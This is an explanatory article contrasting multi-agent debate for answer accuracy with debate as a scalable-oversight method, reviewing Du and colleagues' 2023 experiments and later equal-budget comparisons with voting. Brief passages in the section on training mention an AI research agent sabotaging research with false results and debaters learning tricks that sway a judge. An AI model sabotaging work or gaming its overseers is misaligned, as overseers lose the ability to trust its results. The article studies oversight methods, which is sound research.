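# Multi-agent debate for accuracy and debate for AI oversight: two methods with one name

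## The two methods called debate

In AI research, "debate" refers to two methods. In both, large language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) exchange answers and arguments about a question. Multi-agent debate aims to produce a more accurate answer, while debate for oversight aims to let a person or a weaker model supervise models whose work is too hard to check directly. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) also distinguishes the methods by purpose.

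*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) popularized a form of multi-agent debate in which a program sends one question to several agents. An agent is one running instance of a language model, and all the agents may be copies of the same model. Each agent first answers alone. The program then adds the other agents' answers to each agent's next prompt (the text a model receives as input) and asks for an updated answer. A round is a pass in which every agent answers once, and the program runs two or more rounds. There is no judge, and no agent has a side to defend. Ideally, the agents converge on one answer; if they don't, the program can take the most common one. The exchange serves only to produce this final answer for the user.

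Debate for oversight, which goes back to Irving, Christiano and Amodei's *AI safety via debate* (2018), gives the debaters opposed interests, since each aims only to win. Two debaters receive a question, and each argues for its own answer. They take turns attacking each other's claims and defending their own for a set number of rounds. A judge, who may know less or reason less well than either of them, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side tends to win. The output is the judge's verdict, which developers can use as a reward when they train the debaters.

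### Nine answers from one model

Copies of one model have something to debate because a language model rarely gives exactly the same answer twice. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so the same question gets more or less the same answer every time. Under sampling, the program draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw. Near zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token, and at higher values unlikely tokens get a better chance. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, so a single different word early on can lead to a different calculation and a different result. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju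 and colleagues, 2021) set the temperature to 0 when a model had one guess at a problem and to 0.7 when it had a hundred.

Chain of thought is the practice of prompting a single model to reason step by step before it answers, which makes variation between its answers easier to see. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) did this in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* by placing a few worked examples before the question, each with its intermediate steps, so that the model would continue in the same way. Asked about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, a model that follows the pattern writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9 before answering 9. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" can prompt this reasoning without worked examples. Chain of thought can be combined with multi-agent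 debate, since every agent in a debate can reason step by step.

The simplest way to choose among a model's different answers to a question is to count them. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), samples many chains of thought from one model, each without access to the others. It then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer.

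Here is a made-up case. A school buys 6 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 5 pencils to each of 9 children; how many pencils are left? The right answer is 72 − 45 = 27. Nine samples come back as follows:

27, 67, 27, 63, 27, 67, 17, 27, 28

The answer 27 wins the vote with four of the nine samples, although the other five are wrong. Two chains subtracted 5 pencils once instead of nine times and got 67, and the other three made one mistake each. Wang and colleagues base the method on the idea that correct chains tend to agree in their final answer more than incorrect ones do. So the right answer doesn't need a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right only 30% of the time. A vote can still recover the right answer as long as the wrong ones are spread across different answers.

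Wrong answers don't always scatter. If six of the nine samples had made the 67 mistake, the vote would have returned 67, and a vote over a hundred more samples from the same model would probably have returned it again. Voting finds a model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. With two possible answers and nine independent samples, the majority is right about 73% of the time if each sample is right with probability 0.6, but only about 27% of the time if that probability is 0.4. Self-consistency also needs answers that a program can match against each other, such as numbers or letters, so it has no obvious way to take a vote among nine essays.

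### What counts as the same budget

A debate among three agents over three rounds takes nine model calls, where a call is one request for one reply. If the final answer beats that of a single chain of thought, which takes one call, the improvement may come from the exchange of arguments or from the eight extra calls. An equal-budget comparison separates these explanations by giving each method the same number of calls or tokens. The natural baseline for this debate is self-consistency with nine samples. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) uses this control, drawing the nine samples from the same model at the same spread of temperatures.

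The debate processes more tokens than the vote in the same number of calls, because its agents also read earlier answers. If the question takes 100 tokens and each answer 200, nine independent samples process 9 × 300 = 2,700 tokens. The first round of the debate takes 900. In the second, each agent reads the question and all three answers, including its own, and writes a new one. That takes 900 tokens per agent, or 2,700 in all. If the agents keep the whole transcript in view, the third round takes 1,500 tokens per agent, or 4,500 in all. The debate then processes 8,100 tokens in total, three times as many as the vote.

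*Think More or Read More?* (2026) compares debate with self-consistency at an equal token budget. Self-consistency can use the whole budget for reasoning, while debate must use part of it to read other agents' answers. Neither call counts nor token counts are neutral measures. Counting calls ignores reading, and counting all tokens equally ignores that providers usually charge less for tokens read than for tokens written.

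### Answering and training

The two methods are also used at different stages. A developer first trains a model by adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its predictions). At inference time, when the trained model answers questions, the weights stay fixed. Multi-agent debate is an inference-time method. It changes the prompts and the number of calls the program makes, and the program must repeat those calls for every new question.

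Debate for oversight began as a proposal for training models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a score, and training shifts the model's weights towards outputs that score well. The model gets better at whatever scores well, whether or not the developer intended it. In debate for oversight, the judge's verdict supplies the score. Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the model can simply answer without a debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, works through one use of this training, in which an AI company uses debate to train a research agent to be honest so that it will not sabotage the company's research, for example by producing false results.

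The line between the two stages does not perfectly separate the two methods. Du and colleagues suggest that answers from multi-agent debate could become new training data, while much of the experimental work on oversight involves no training. Researchers prompt existing models to act as debaters and measure how often the judge picks the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues do this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), and they treat the result as a proxy for how good a training signal the judge would give. A weakness of this proxy is that training would reward debaters for anything that sways the judge, including tricks that a model that is only prompted never tries.

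### The judge and what the judge lacks

Developers train chatbots on human judgement by having people rate or compare answers and favouring the ones they prefer. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Someone who has ten minutes to rate two programs of several thousand lines will probably prefer the one that looks tidier. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. It is called "scalable" in the hope that supervision can keep up as the systems improve. The usual strategy is to have AI help supervisors give accurate feedback on work they could not have assessed alone. Debate for oversight is one version of this strategy.

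The judge is the person or model that reads the arguments and gives the verdict. Human judges are slow and expensive, so many experiments use a weaker language model instead. They also use questions whose answers the researchers already know, unlike in real use, so that they can count how often the judge is right. To interpret the count, researchers compare it with the judge's accuracy when it answers without help and with its accuracy under consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it.

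Kenton and colleagues run each consultancy question twice, once with the consultant arguing for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, and let the judge question the consultant. A judge who always believed the consultant would score 50%, the same as guessing on two-option questions. This imitates a bad case of ordinary human feedback, in which the rater cannot tell a correct answer from an incorrect one that sounds just as good. Debate adds an opponent with an incentive to point out errors.

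Experimenters make the judge weaker than the debaters in one of two ways. With an information gap, the judge lacks a text that the debaters can read. For example, two flatmates who disagree about whether their lease allows a dog might ask a friend to decide. They can read clauses aloud to the friend, who has never seen the lease. The friend may reason as well as they do, and one accurately quoted clause could settle the matter. With a capability gap, the judge has the same information as the debaters but reasons less well. This is the position of a casual chess player who watches two grandmasters disagree about the best move. She can see the whole board, but she can't work out where each move leads.

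An experimenter can easily create an information gap by withholding a document from the judge, and the debaters can then pass on parts of it. In their experiments with withheld texts, Kenton and colleagues supply a tool that checks whether a quoted passage occurs in the source. To create a capability gap, they use a smaller model as the judge and withhold nothing. They regard the withheld text as an artificial handicap, and they expect that in the long run, far more capable AI will differ from people in reasoning as well as knowledge. A result from one kind of gap therefore may not hold for the other.

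### The question sets

Most experiments on either method draw on a small stock of benchmarks, public sets of questions with known answers.

- GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues put together, contains about 8,500 grade-school maths word problems that take between two and eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues' *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), contains 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law and medicine.
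- CommonsenseQA, by Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018), contains 12,247 five-option questions about everyday knowledge, such as where on a river one could fill a cup by holding it upright (at a waterfall).
- QuALITY, by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), contains 6,737 four-option questions about stories and articles of roughly 5,000 tokens, by writers who had read the whole text.
- GPQA contains very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which its makers call "Google-proof" because a web search is not supposed to give the answer away.

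QuALITY suits an information gap because the experimenter can show the story to the debaters but not to the judge. For about half of its questions, most readers answered incorrectly when they had only 45 seconds with the text and the question, so a quick keyword search is often not enough. The other four have no passage to withhold, and experimenters who use them for oversight normally rely on a capability gap. GPQA can be used with either gap, since Kenton and colleagues also built a version in which the debaters, but not the judge, see an expert's explanation of the correct answer.

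Accuracy figures on MMLU or GSM8K from oversight experiments and from multi-agent debate are not directly comparable, because tests with the same name can differ in difficulty. For their oversight experiments, Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions to two options, the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 50%, compared with 25% on the original MMLU. In their version of GSM8K, the judge chooses between two pieces of program code, one of which computes the right number, whereas in the original a model has to find the number itself.

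## The 2023 experiment that made multi-agent debate popular

Du and colleagues posted their preprint in May 2023, about half a year after the release of ChatGPT. Four of the five worked at MIT and the fifth, Igor Mordatch, at Google. They took inspiration from *The Society of Mind*, in which the AI researcher Marvin Minsky describes the mind as a collection of simple parts that work together. They also compared the method to a careful student checking an exam answer by solving the problem in two ways and going back over both if the results differ. In 2024 they presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It adds experiments and changes a few numbers, one of which is important for the comparison with voting.

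### What the program asks the agents

Du and colleagues released their code, and the script for GSM8K, the set of grade-school maths problems, runs as follows.

1. The program opens three separate conversations with the same model and puts the same problem to each. Each agent answers without seeing the others.
2. The program copies the other two agents' answers into each agent's conversation and asks for an answer again. The agent can still see the problem and its own earlier answer.
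3. All three agents reply. They work from the answers of the previous round, so no agent sees another's revision until the next round.
4. If there are more rounds to run, the program repeats steps 2 and 3.
5. The program picks out the number in each agent's last reply and returns the most common one. If all three differ, it returns the first agent's number.

Only the request in step 2 distinguishes this method from asking the same question several times. For GSM8K, it consists of the other agents' solutions, the words "Using the solutions from other agents as additional information", and a request to answer the problem, which is repeated. The arithmetic prompt asks the agent to use the other opinions "carefully as additional advice", and the MMLU prompt also asks it to examine its own solution. None of the prompts tells an agent to argue, defend its first answer or win. They ask for something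 closer to a second opinion, though the agents do sometimes point out each other's mistakes.

The method doesn't require access to the model's weights or probabilities. Anyone who could send prompts to ChatGPT in 2023 could try it, which probably helped make it popular.

### The treasure chest

The main worked example has two agents and three rounds. The agents must work out how many gems are in a treasure chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

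In round 1, Agent 2 does this sum and answers 595. Agent 1 subtracts the 35 in the wrong place, gets an equation it can't solve, and tries values until it settles on 40 rubies and 225 gems. In round 2, each agent reads the other's solution. Agent 1 writes that there are 140 rubies, as Agent 2 found, but it keeps part of its old mistake and also subtracts 35 from the emeralds, which gives 245 emeralds and a total of 560. Agent 2 stays at 595. In round 3, Agent 1 writes that it agrees with 595, and the debate ends with both agents on the right answer.

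A vote after round 1 could not have settled this problem, because the two agents gave different answers. The correction in round 2 also looks real, since Agent 1 redoes the ruby step and gets it right. Round 3 is harder to interpret, because Agent 1 does no calculation in its last reply. It only states that it has reviewed the solutions and agrees, which it could have written even if Agent 2 had been wrong.

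In one of the failed debates that Du and colleagues print, an agent seems to give up a correct answer for the other agent's wrong one. Courtney reports that 48 people attended a concert, which overstates the real number by 20%. In round 1, Agent 1 correctly calculates 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40, while Agent 2 takes 20% off 48, gets 38.4, and answers 38. In round 2, Agent 1 writes that the other solution is incorrect, but then does the same calculation and also answers 38. Both agents give 38 in round 3.

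In another problem, the agents must work out how many toys per hour the fifth worker in a factory makes. The correct answer is 18. The agents first answer 22 and 2. In round 2, Agent 2 reaches 18, while Agent 1 answers 7. In round 3, both divide 18 by 5, which the problem gives no reason to do, and agree on 3.6. An agent can therefore find the correct answer during a debate and abandon it before the end.

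### Six tasks

Nearly all the experiments used gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, a March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, with three agents and two rounds. Each agent revised its answer only once, so the treasure-chest debate is longer than the debates that produced the main results.

Three of the tasks test reasoning. In the arithmetic task, the model works out expressions such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. The second task is GSM8K. In the third, the model proposes the next move in a grandmaster chess game, and the chess program Stockfish scores the resulting position. The other three tasks test factual accuracy. The model answers MMLU questions, names a legal destination for a chess piece, and writes short biographies of computer scientists. Most tasks had 100 questions, but the next-move task had 300 games and the biography task used facts about 524 scientists.

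The experiment compared debate with three baselines: a single answer from one agent, reflection (the program asks one agent to double-check its own answer), and a majority vote over independent answers. On GSM8K, the majority vote amounts to self-consistency because the prompt asks for an explanation before the final number.

| Task | One agent | Reflection | Vote (2023) | Vote (2024) | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
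| Arithmetic, % | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 72.1 ± 4.5 | 69.0 ± 4.6 | 75.0 ± 3.9 | 81.8 ± 2.3 |
| GSM8K, % | 77.0 ± 4.2 | 75.0 ± 4.3 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 81.0 ± 3.9 | 85.0 ± 3.5 |
| Chess move quality, Stockfish score | 91.4 ± 10.6 | 102.1 ± 11.9 | 102.2 ± 6.2 | 105.2 ± 5.9 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |
| MMLU, % | 63.9 ± 4.8 | 57.7 ± 5.0 | none | 67.0 ± 4.7 | 71.1 ± 4.6 |
| Legal chess moves, % | 29.3 ± 2.6 | 38.8 ± 2.9 | none | 36.0 ± 2.8 | 45.2 ± 2.9 |
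| Biographies, % | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 68.3 ± 2.9 | none | none | 73.8 ± 2.3 |

Debate has the highest score in every row. It scored 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent, and 85.0% on GSM8K, compared with 77.0%. Reflection, in which the model reviews its own answer, scored lower than a single agent on GSM8K and MMLU.

To score a biography, Du and colleagues had ChatGPT judge whether the text was consistent with each fact on a list from Wikipedia, and they left out the facts on which it answered "uncertain". They checked 100 of these judgements by hand and found 93 correct. But an invented claim doesn't lower the score if the list doesn't cover it. In one printed example, an agent credits the computer scientist David S. Johnson with the 2013 Turing Award, which he never won, and the claim remains after the debate.

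The 2024 version adds experiments on what the agents gain from each other. When the agents saw only the others' final answers, debate scored 77.5% on arithmetic, 81.6% on GSM8K and 63.0% on MMLU. All three scores are lower than with the reasoning included, and the MMLU score is no better than one agent's alone. Du and colleagues also combined several agents that each reflected on their own answers. This scored 76.0% on arithmetic, 80.0% on GSM8K and 65.0% on MMLU, about the same as a plain vote. Both results suggest that some of the gain comes from the content of the other agents' reasoning, though the differences on MMLU and GSM8K amount to only a few questions.

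### More agents, more rounds, more stubborn agents

Du and colleagues varied the number of agents and rounds on the arithmetic task. With two rounds, accuracy rose as they added agents. With three agents, it rose with each round up to the fourth, and further rounds made little difference. In larger debates, the agents' combined answers became too long for the model to read at once, so ChatGPT summarized them. In three-agent debates, accuracy was higher with summaries than without, at 87.0% instead of 85.0% on GSM8K and 73.0% instead of 71.1% on MMLU, a difference of about two questions on each.

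The experiment also compared two prompts, differing by a few words, to test how readily the agents give way. One asks for an updated response "based off the opinion of other agents". The other asks the agent to use that opinion "as additional advice", which makes it more likely to keep its own answer, or more "stubborn", in the preprint's word. On GSM8K, the stubborn agents took longer to agree but did better in the end. After three rounds, GPT-3.5 agents agreed on 92.3% of problems with the stubborn prompt and 96.1% with the other. For GPT-4 agents, the figures were 97.0% and 99.7%, respectively.

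Quick agreement is not a sign that a debate is working. Du and colleagues describe the agents as "agreeable" and suspect that training on human feedback is partly responsible. In the 2024 version of their paper, they compared two 7-billion-weight versions of Llama, Meta's open model. Agents using the version trained on human feedback reached agreement on 62.7% of GSM8K problems and every MMLU question, compared with 51.3% and 74.3% for agents using the version without that training.

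Making the agents different may also help. MMLU accuracy rose from 71.1% to 74.2% when the prompts told the agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician. In a small test with two different models, ChatGPT alone solved 14 of 20 GSM8K problems and Google's Bard alone solved 11, while the two together solved 17. Twenty problems are too few to say much about mixed groups, but later researchers pursued the idea.

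### Was it the debate or the extra calls?

A single agent uses one model call per question, reflection uses two, and a debate among three agents over two rounds uses six. Debate's gains over a single agent could therefore come from the extra calls alone.

The vote is therefore the baseline that matters. The preprint doesn't state how many answers the vote used. In the 2024 version, Du and colleagues specify six, to match the computation used by the debate, and the vote's arithmetic score rises from 69.0% to 75.0%. That nearly halves debate's lead, from 12.8 points to 6.8. They don't explain the change. A smaller vote in 2023 would account for it, except that the vote's GSM8K score is 81.0% in both versions.

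The preprint reports no vote for the three factual tasks because the responses are hard to compare. That reason holds for biographies but not for MMLU, where every answer is one of four letters. The 2024 version adds a vote for MMLU, which scores 67.0%. Debate beats the vote by 4.1 points, more than half of its 7.2-point gain over a single agent, but with about 100 questions, that lead is only about four questions.

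The ± figures in the table are standard errors, which estimate how far a score would typically move if Du and colleagues had drawn a different sample of questions. About 95% of samples should land within two standard errors of the true value. For GSM8K, that puts debate between 78% and 92% and the vote between 73% and 89%. These ranges mostly overlap, so the four-question gap between debate and the vote could be due to chance. Even the ranges for debate and a single agent overlap.

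Du and colleagues do not report how many problems debate got right and the vote got wrong, or the reverse. Both methods answered the same questions, so comparing these counts would have been a better test, because it removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard sample. They did repeat the GSM8K experiment on two more sets of problems, where debate beat the vote by 5 and 8 points, after 4 points on the original set. Across all three sets, debate averaged 83.3% and the vote 77.7%. Three leads are better evidence than one, and debate probably had a real but modest advantage with this model.

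The arithmetic result is hard to reconcile with the stated sample of 100 problems. A score of 81.8% isn't possible on exactly 100 problems if each counts as right or wrong, and a standard error of 2.3 points is what roughly 280 problems would give.

The 2024 version also compares a much larger vote, of 50 answers, with a debate of 10 agents over two rounds, which takes 20 calls. Debate still won, by 96.0% to 92.0% on arithmetic, 89.0% to 85.0% on GSM8K and 71.0% to 67.0% on MMLU. This is the paper's best evidence that debate does something a vote doesn't. On MMLU, though, the vote of 50 scored the same as the vote of six, so for about a third of the questions the model's most common answer was probably wrong and more samples couldn't help. Debate also did no better on MMLU with ten agents than with three. If the 100 questions were the same each time, the two MMLU comparisons may rest on the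 same four or so questions.

The six-answer vote and the debate also produced similar amounts of text, about 564 and 548 tokens respectively per arithmetic question and 660 and 524 per GSM8K problem. On MMLU the debate produced more, 528 tokens to the vote's 422. These counts exclude the text the agents read, so they understate the debate's total token use. Later researchers ran stricter equal-budget comparisons with other models.

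### Confident agreement on wrong answers

Du and colleagues list three limits in the preprint. The method requires more computation than prompting a single model. In long debates, the agents tended to respond only to the most recent messages. The agents also often converged on a wrong answer, then confidently wrote that it was correct and that everyone agreed on it.

In the simplest of their examples, Jack has 60 dishes and 30 socks, Peter has 60 socks and 30 dishes, and the question is how many items they have together. The answer is 180. Both agents leave out Jack's 60 dishes in round 1 and answer 120. In rounds 2 and 3, each agent reads a solution identical to its own, which contains nothing that could correct its mistake, and writes that it agrees.

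Debate can also make an uncertain answer look well checked. Two agents disagreed about whether the computer scientist Tomás Lozano-Pérez was born in Spain or Cuba. In the next round, both wrote that further research had confirmed Cuba. Cuba is correct, but the agents had no way to do research and had only read each other's answers. In a separate measurement on the arithmetic task, the model's probabilities for its own words rose with every round. Du and colleagues take this as growing confidence, though such confidence would have been misplaced in the socks example.

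The 2024 version no longer lists agreement on wrong answers among its limitations, although the appendix still mentions that debates sometimes converged on an incorrect value. The problem still appears in larger tests, where the agents agreed on 89.2% of MMLU questions but the debate got only 71.1% right. On at least 18% of the questions, then, all the agents must have agreed on a wrong answer.

### What Du and colleagues claim

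The paper's main claim is that debate among copies of a language model gives more accurate answers on all six tasks than the same model alone, with or without reflection. It calls the improvement in mathematical and strategic reasoning significant but reports no significance test. It also claims that the best results require both several agents and several rounds, which the arithmetic experiments support, and that the agents almost always converge on one answer. In the 2024 version, they converged in 88.6% to 96.0% of cases, depending on the task.

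Du and colleagues also argue that debate does more than spread a correct answer from one agent to the rest, since sometimes every agent starts out wrong and the group still ends up right. For 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, two agents answered 269 and 369 in round 1, and both gave the correct 275 in round 2. A vote over the first answers could not have produced 275. But a model that makes an arithmetic mistake may also get the sum right on a second attempt without any help, so a single case like this can't show how much the exchange contributed.

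According to the paper, the models are not guaranteed to converge on one answer, and the answer can be wrong when they do. The paper doesn't claim that debate takes less computation than the alternatives, or present it as a way to supervise AI. It mentions Irving and colleagues' proposal only as similar earlier work in which people assess the debate. When MIT News reported on the paper in September 2023, one commentator asked whether people could better judge a model's answers if they saw the deliberation behind them. The experiment can't answer that question, because a program collects the final answers and nobody has to be convinced.

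The GPT-3.5 scores are now out of date, and GPT-4 was already available when the 2024 version appeared. With GPT-4, a single agent scored 82.0% on the MMLU questions, a vote 84.0% and debate 88.0%. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the scores were 47.0%, 45.0% and 56.0%. Debate still scored highest on both sets, but the standard errors were about four points on MMLU and five on MATH, so these tests have the same weaknesses as the GPT-3.5 ones.

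### Later uses

The method is now most visible as a template for developers. *Multi-Agent Debate*, a page in the documentation for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems, presents it as a standard design pattern, with GSM8K as the example. In this version, solver agents exchange answers and refine them over several turns. Each solver reads the answers of only some of the others, which reduces the amount of text the agents process. A separate aggregator agent hands out the problems.

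AgentScope, another framework, offers a similar workflow called *Multi-Agent Debate*, in which a moderator weighs the arguments and decides when the agents have found the correct answer. Its documentation credits a different 2023 paper, *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, in which one model proposes an answer, another opposes it and a third moderates. A developer who uses a framework's "multi-agent debate" may therefore get a procedure quite unlike that of Du and colleagues, with assigned sides and something close to a judge.

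The publicly documented commercial product closest to multi-agent debate is probably a version of Grok. According to xAI's guide, *Multi Agent*, either 4 or 16 agents "discuss and collaborate" on a request, and a leader agent combines their findings into one answer. The agents can search the web and specialize in different parts of the task. xAI does not call this debate, and the agents do not vote. By default, users see only the leader's answer and tool calls, but they pay for every agent's tokens.

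## Multi-agent debate against voting at equal cost

In Du and colleagues' experiments, debate beat voting by four to eight points, but most of those results came from one 2023 model and about 100 questions per task. Other researchers have since repeated the comparison with newer models and more questions, and in most of their tests voting did at least as well as debate.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Huang and colleagues compared debate with self-consistency voting on GSM8K, using the same number of answers for each. With three agents and two rounds, as in Du and colleagues' main experiments, debate did no better than voting. *Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024) found that debate had no reliable advantage over other ways of combining several answers. *Rethinking the Bounds of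 LLM Reasoning* (2024) reported that a single agent could match a debate if its prompt described the problem in enough detail.

These tests were narrow. Huang and colleagues used one set of school maths problems and one size of debate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* that Smit and colleagues concentrated on medical questions, and that the other 2024 paper tested its single agent on only three datasets, using a prompt tuned for the purpose.

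### Five debate methods on nine benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues ran a much broader test, with five debate methods, nine benchmarks and four models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Besides Du and colleagues' method, they tested these four:

- Multi-Persona is the method with a proposer, an opponent and a moderator that AgentScope's documentation credits.
- Exchange-of-Thought gives three agents different characters, such as a diligent one and one who cares about details, and takes their confidence into account.
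- ChatEval gives the agents different roles, lets them discuss the question and takes a vote.
- AgentVerse assigns the roles as it goes along, and on programming tasks it also runs the agents' code.

They set the number of rounds so that each method used about six model calls per question, and ran everything three times. Their baselines were direct answering, chain of thought and self-consistency. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's percentage of correct answers on six of the nine benchmarks. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, and HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks.

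| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 65.3 | 58.1 | 79.5 | 91.1 | 71.7 | 66.7 |
| Chain of thought | 80.7 | 62.8 | 82.9 | 93.6 | 72.9 | 78.1 |
| Self-consistency | 82.1 | 66.3 | 83.8 | 95.7 | 74.0 | none |
| Du and colleagues' method | 74.7 | 62.8 | 80.7 | 94.9 | 75.4 | 68.1 |
| Multi-Persona | 75.5 | 60.5 | 68.1 | 90.9 | 51.9 | 63.0 |
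| Exchange-of-Thought | 67.9 | 61.2 | 80.1 | 91.4 | 75.9 | 73.8 |
| ChatEval | 79.1 | 62.2 | 81.1 | 93.6 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| AgentVerse | 80.4 | 62.1 | 80.7 | 92.7 | 64.5 | 85.6 |

On MMLU, all five debate methods scored below a single chain of thought, which takes one model call. Self-consistency scored higher than both, and had the best result on five of the seven benchmarks where Zhang and colleagues tested it. They did not test it on the two programming benchmarks, where they could not take a vote because many different programs can be correct.

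Zhang and colleagues compared five debate methods with chain of thought in 36 settings (four models on nine benchmarks) and tested whether the differences were larger than chance would explain. By that test, no method beat chain of thought in more than 20% of the settings. Multi-Persona won in none, and the other four won in roughly 15%. The methods did somewhat better in mathematics and worse in programming.

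Zhang and colleagues' table shows that, with GPT-4o-mini, Du and colleagues' method scored below chain of thought on six benchmarks, level with it on MMLU-Pro and above it on GSM8K and MATH. This contradicts the paper's statement that the method scored lower on all nine.

### A direct answer is a weak baseline

Earlier papers reported gains from debate because many of them compared it with a model that answered directly. Zhang and colleagues reproduced these gains with GPT-4o-mini, where the debate methods beat direct answering in 34 of 45 comparisons. On MMLU, Du and colleagues' method scored nine points higher than direct answering but six points lower than chain of thought, so whether debate appeared to help depended on the baseline.

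The second round of a debate gives an agent another chance to reason, and that could account for much of the gain over a direct answer. In one debate that Zhang and colleagues print, three agents are asked what someone who is having fun feels. In the first round, they reply with little more than a letter. They write out reasons only in the second round, after reading each other's answers, and all three then switch to a different option. A prompt for step-by-step reasoning gets the reasons in the first call.

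The same point applies to Zhang and colleagues' comparison. The prompts for Du and colleagues' method and for ChatEval did not explicitly ask for step-by-step reasoning, while the chain-of-thought baseline did, so some of debate's lower accuracy may come from the prompts. Accuracy improved when Zhang and colleagues added chain of thought to these two methods, so the table probably understates how accurate they can be. The comparison with self-consistency has the same weakness, because self-consistency also uses chain of thought.

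Some earlier papers did use chain of thought as a baseline, but those results have not held up well. The Exchange-of-Thought paper reported that its method beat chain of thought, but Zhang and colleagues could reproduce this on GSM8K and CommonsenseQA with only one of their four models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Multi-Persona paper made the comparison only on its own dataset.

### Nine turns or nine votes

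The experiments in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* come closer to isolating the effect of the exchange between agents. They cover 23 open models, most of them small, because a model that already answers nearly everything correctly leaves debate little room to improve it. Three copies of a model debate for three rounds with Du and colleagues' prompts, producing nine answers, and the control is a vote over nine independent answers. Every method gets the same 100 problems per task, except for the biography task, which covers 40 people.

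The table shows average scores across the 23 models. GSM-Symbolic rewords GSM8K problems to check that models have not simply memorized them.

| Task | One agent | Debate | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, % | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K, % | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| GSM-Symbolic, % | 88.8 | 91.5 | 91.1 |
| MMLU, % | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CommonsenseQA, % | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, % | 55.5 | 60.8 | 62.8 |
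| GPQA, % | 49.1 | 54.3 | 54.9 |
| Biographies, % of checkable claims correct | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate scores higher than a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. Arithmetic is too easy to show a gain, since most of the models score close to 100%. Debate and voting show no statistically significant difference on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and voting scores 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

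Debate also takes 1.6 times as long as the vote. The agents write about as many tokens as the nine voters but read many more, so a debate processes 3.4 times as many tokens in total.

The agents correct each other. Of all the agents' answers across the problems, debate changed 7.6% from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. This improves on the first round, but nine independent answers contain enough correct ones for a vote to do just as well.

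### Revising alone

An agent in a debate also reconsiders its own answer, which it could do without reading anyone else's. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separate the effect of reconsidering from the effect of reading other agents' answers. They ran teams of ten copies of a small model for three rounds. In the debate, each agent saw the answers of the other nine. In the control, called isolated self-correction, each agent received the same kind of request to reconsider but saw only its own previous answer. Both teams settled on an answer by vote.

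The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K problems with larger and more unusual ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The last column gives the number of tokens the debate used for every token used by the agents working alone.

| Model and test | One answer, % | Debate, % | Revising alone, % | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
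| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 3.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, hard MMLU | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 2.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B, hard MMLU | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard MMLU | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 2.7 |

Revising alone scored higher in all six rows, though the two Llama gaps are small enough to be chance. On GSM-Hard, Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed a team of Qwen agents solutions to unrelated problems, and that team scored highest of all, at 63.2%. The agents seem to have gained from another attempt, regardless of what they read before it.

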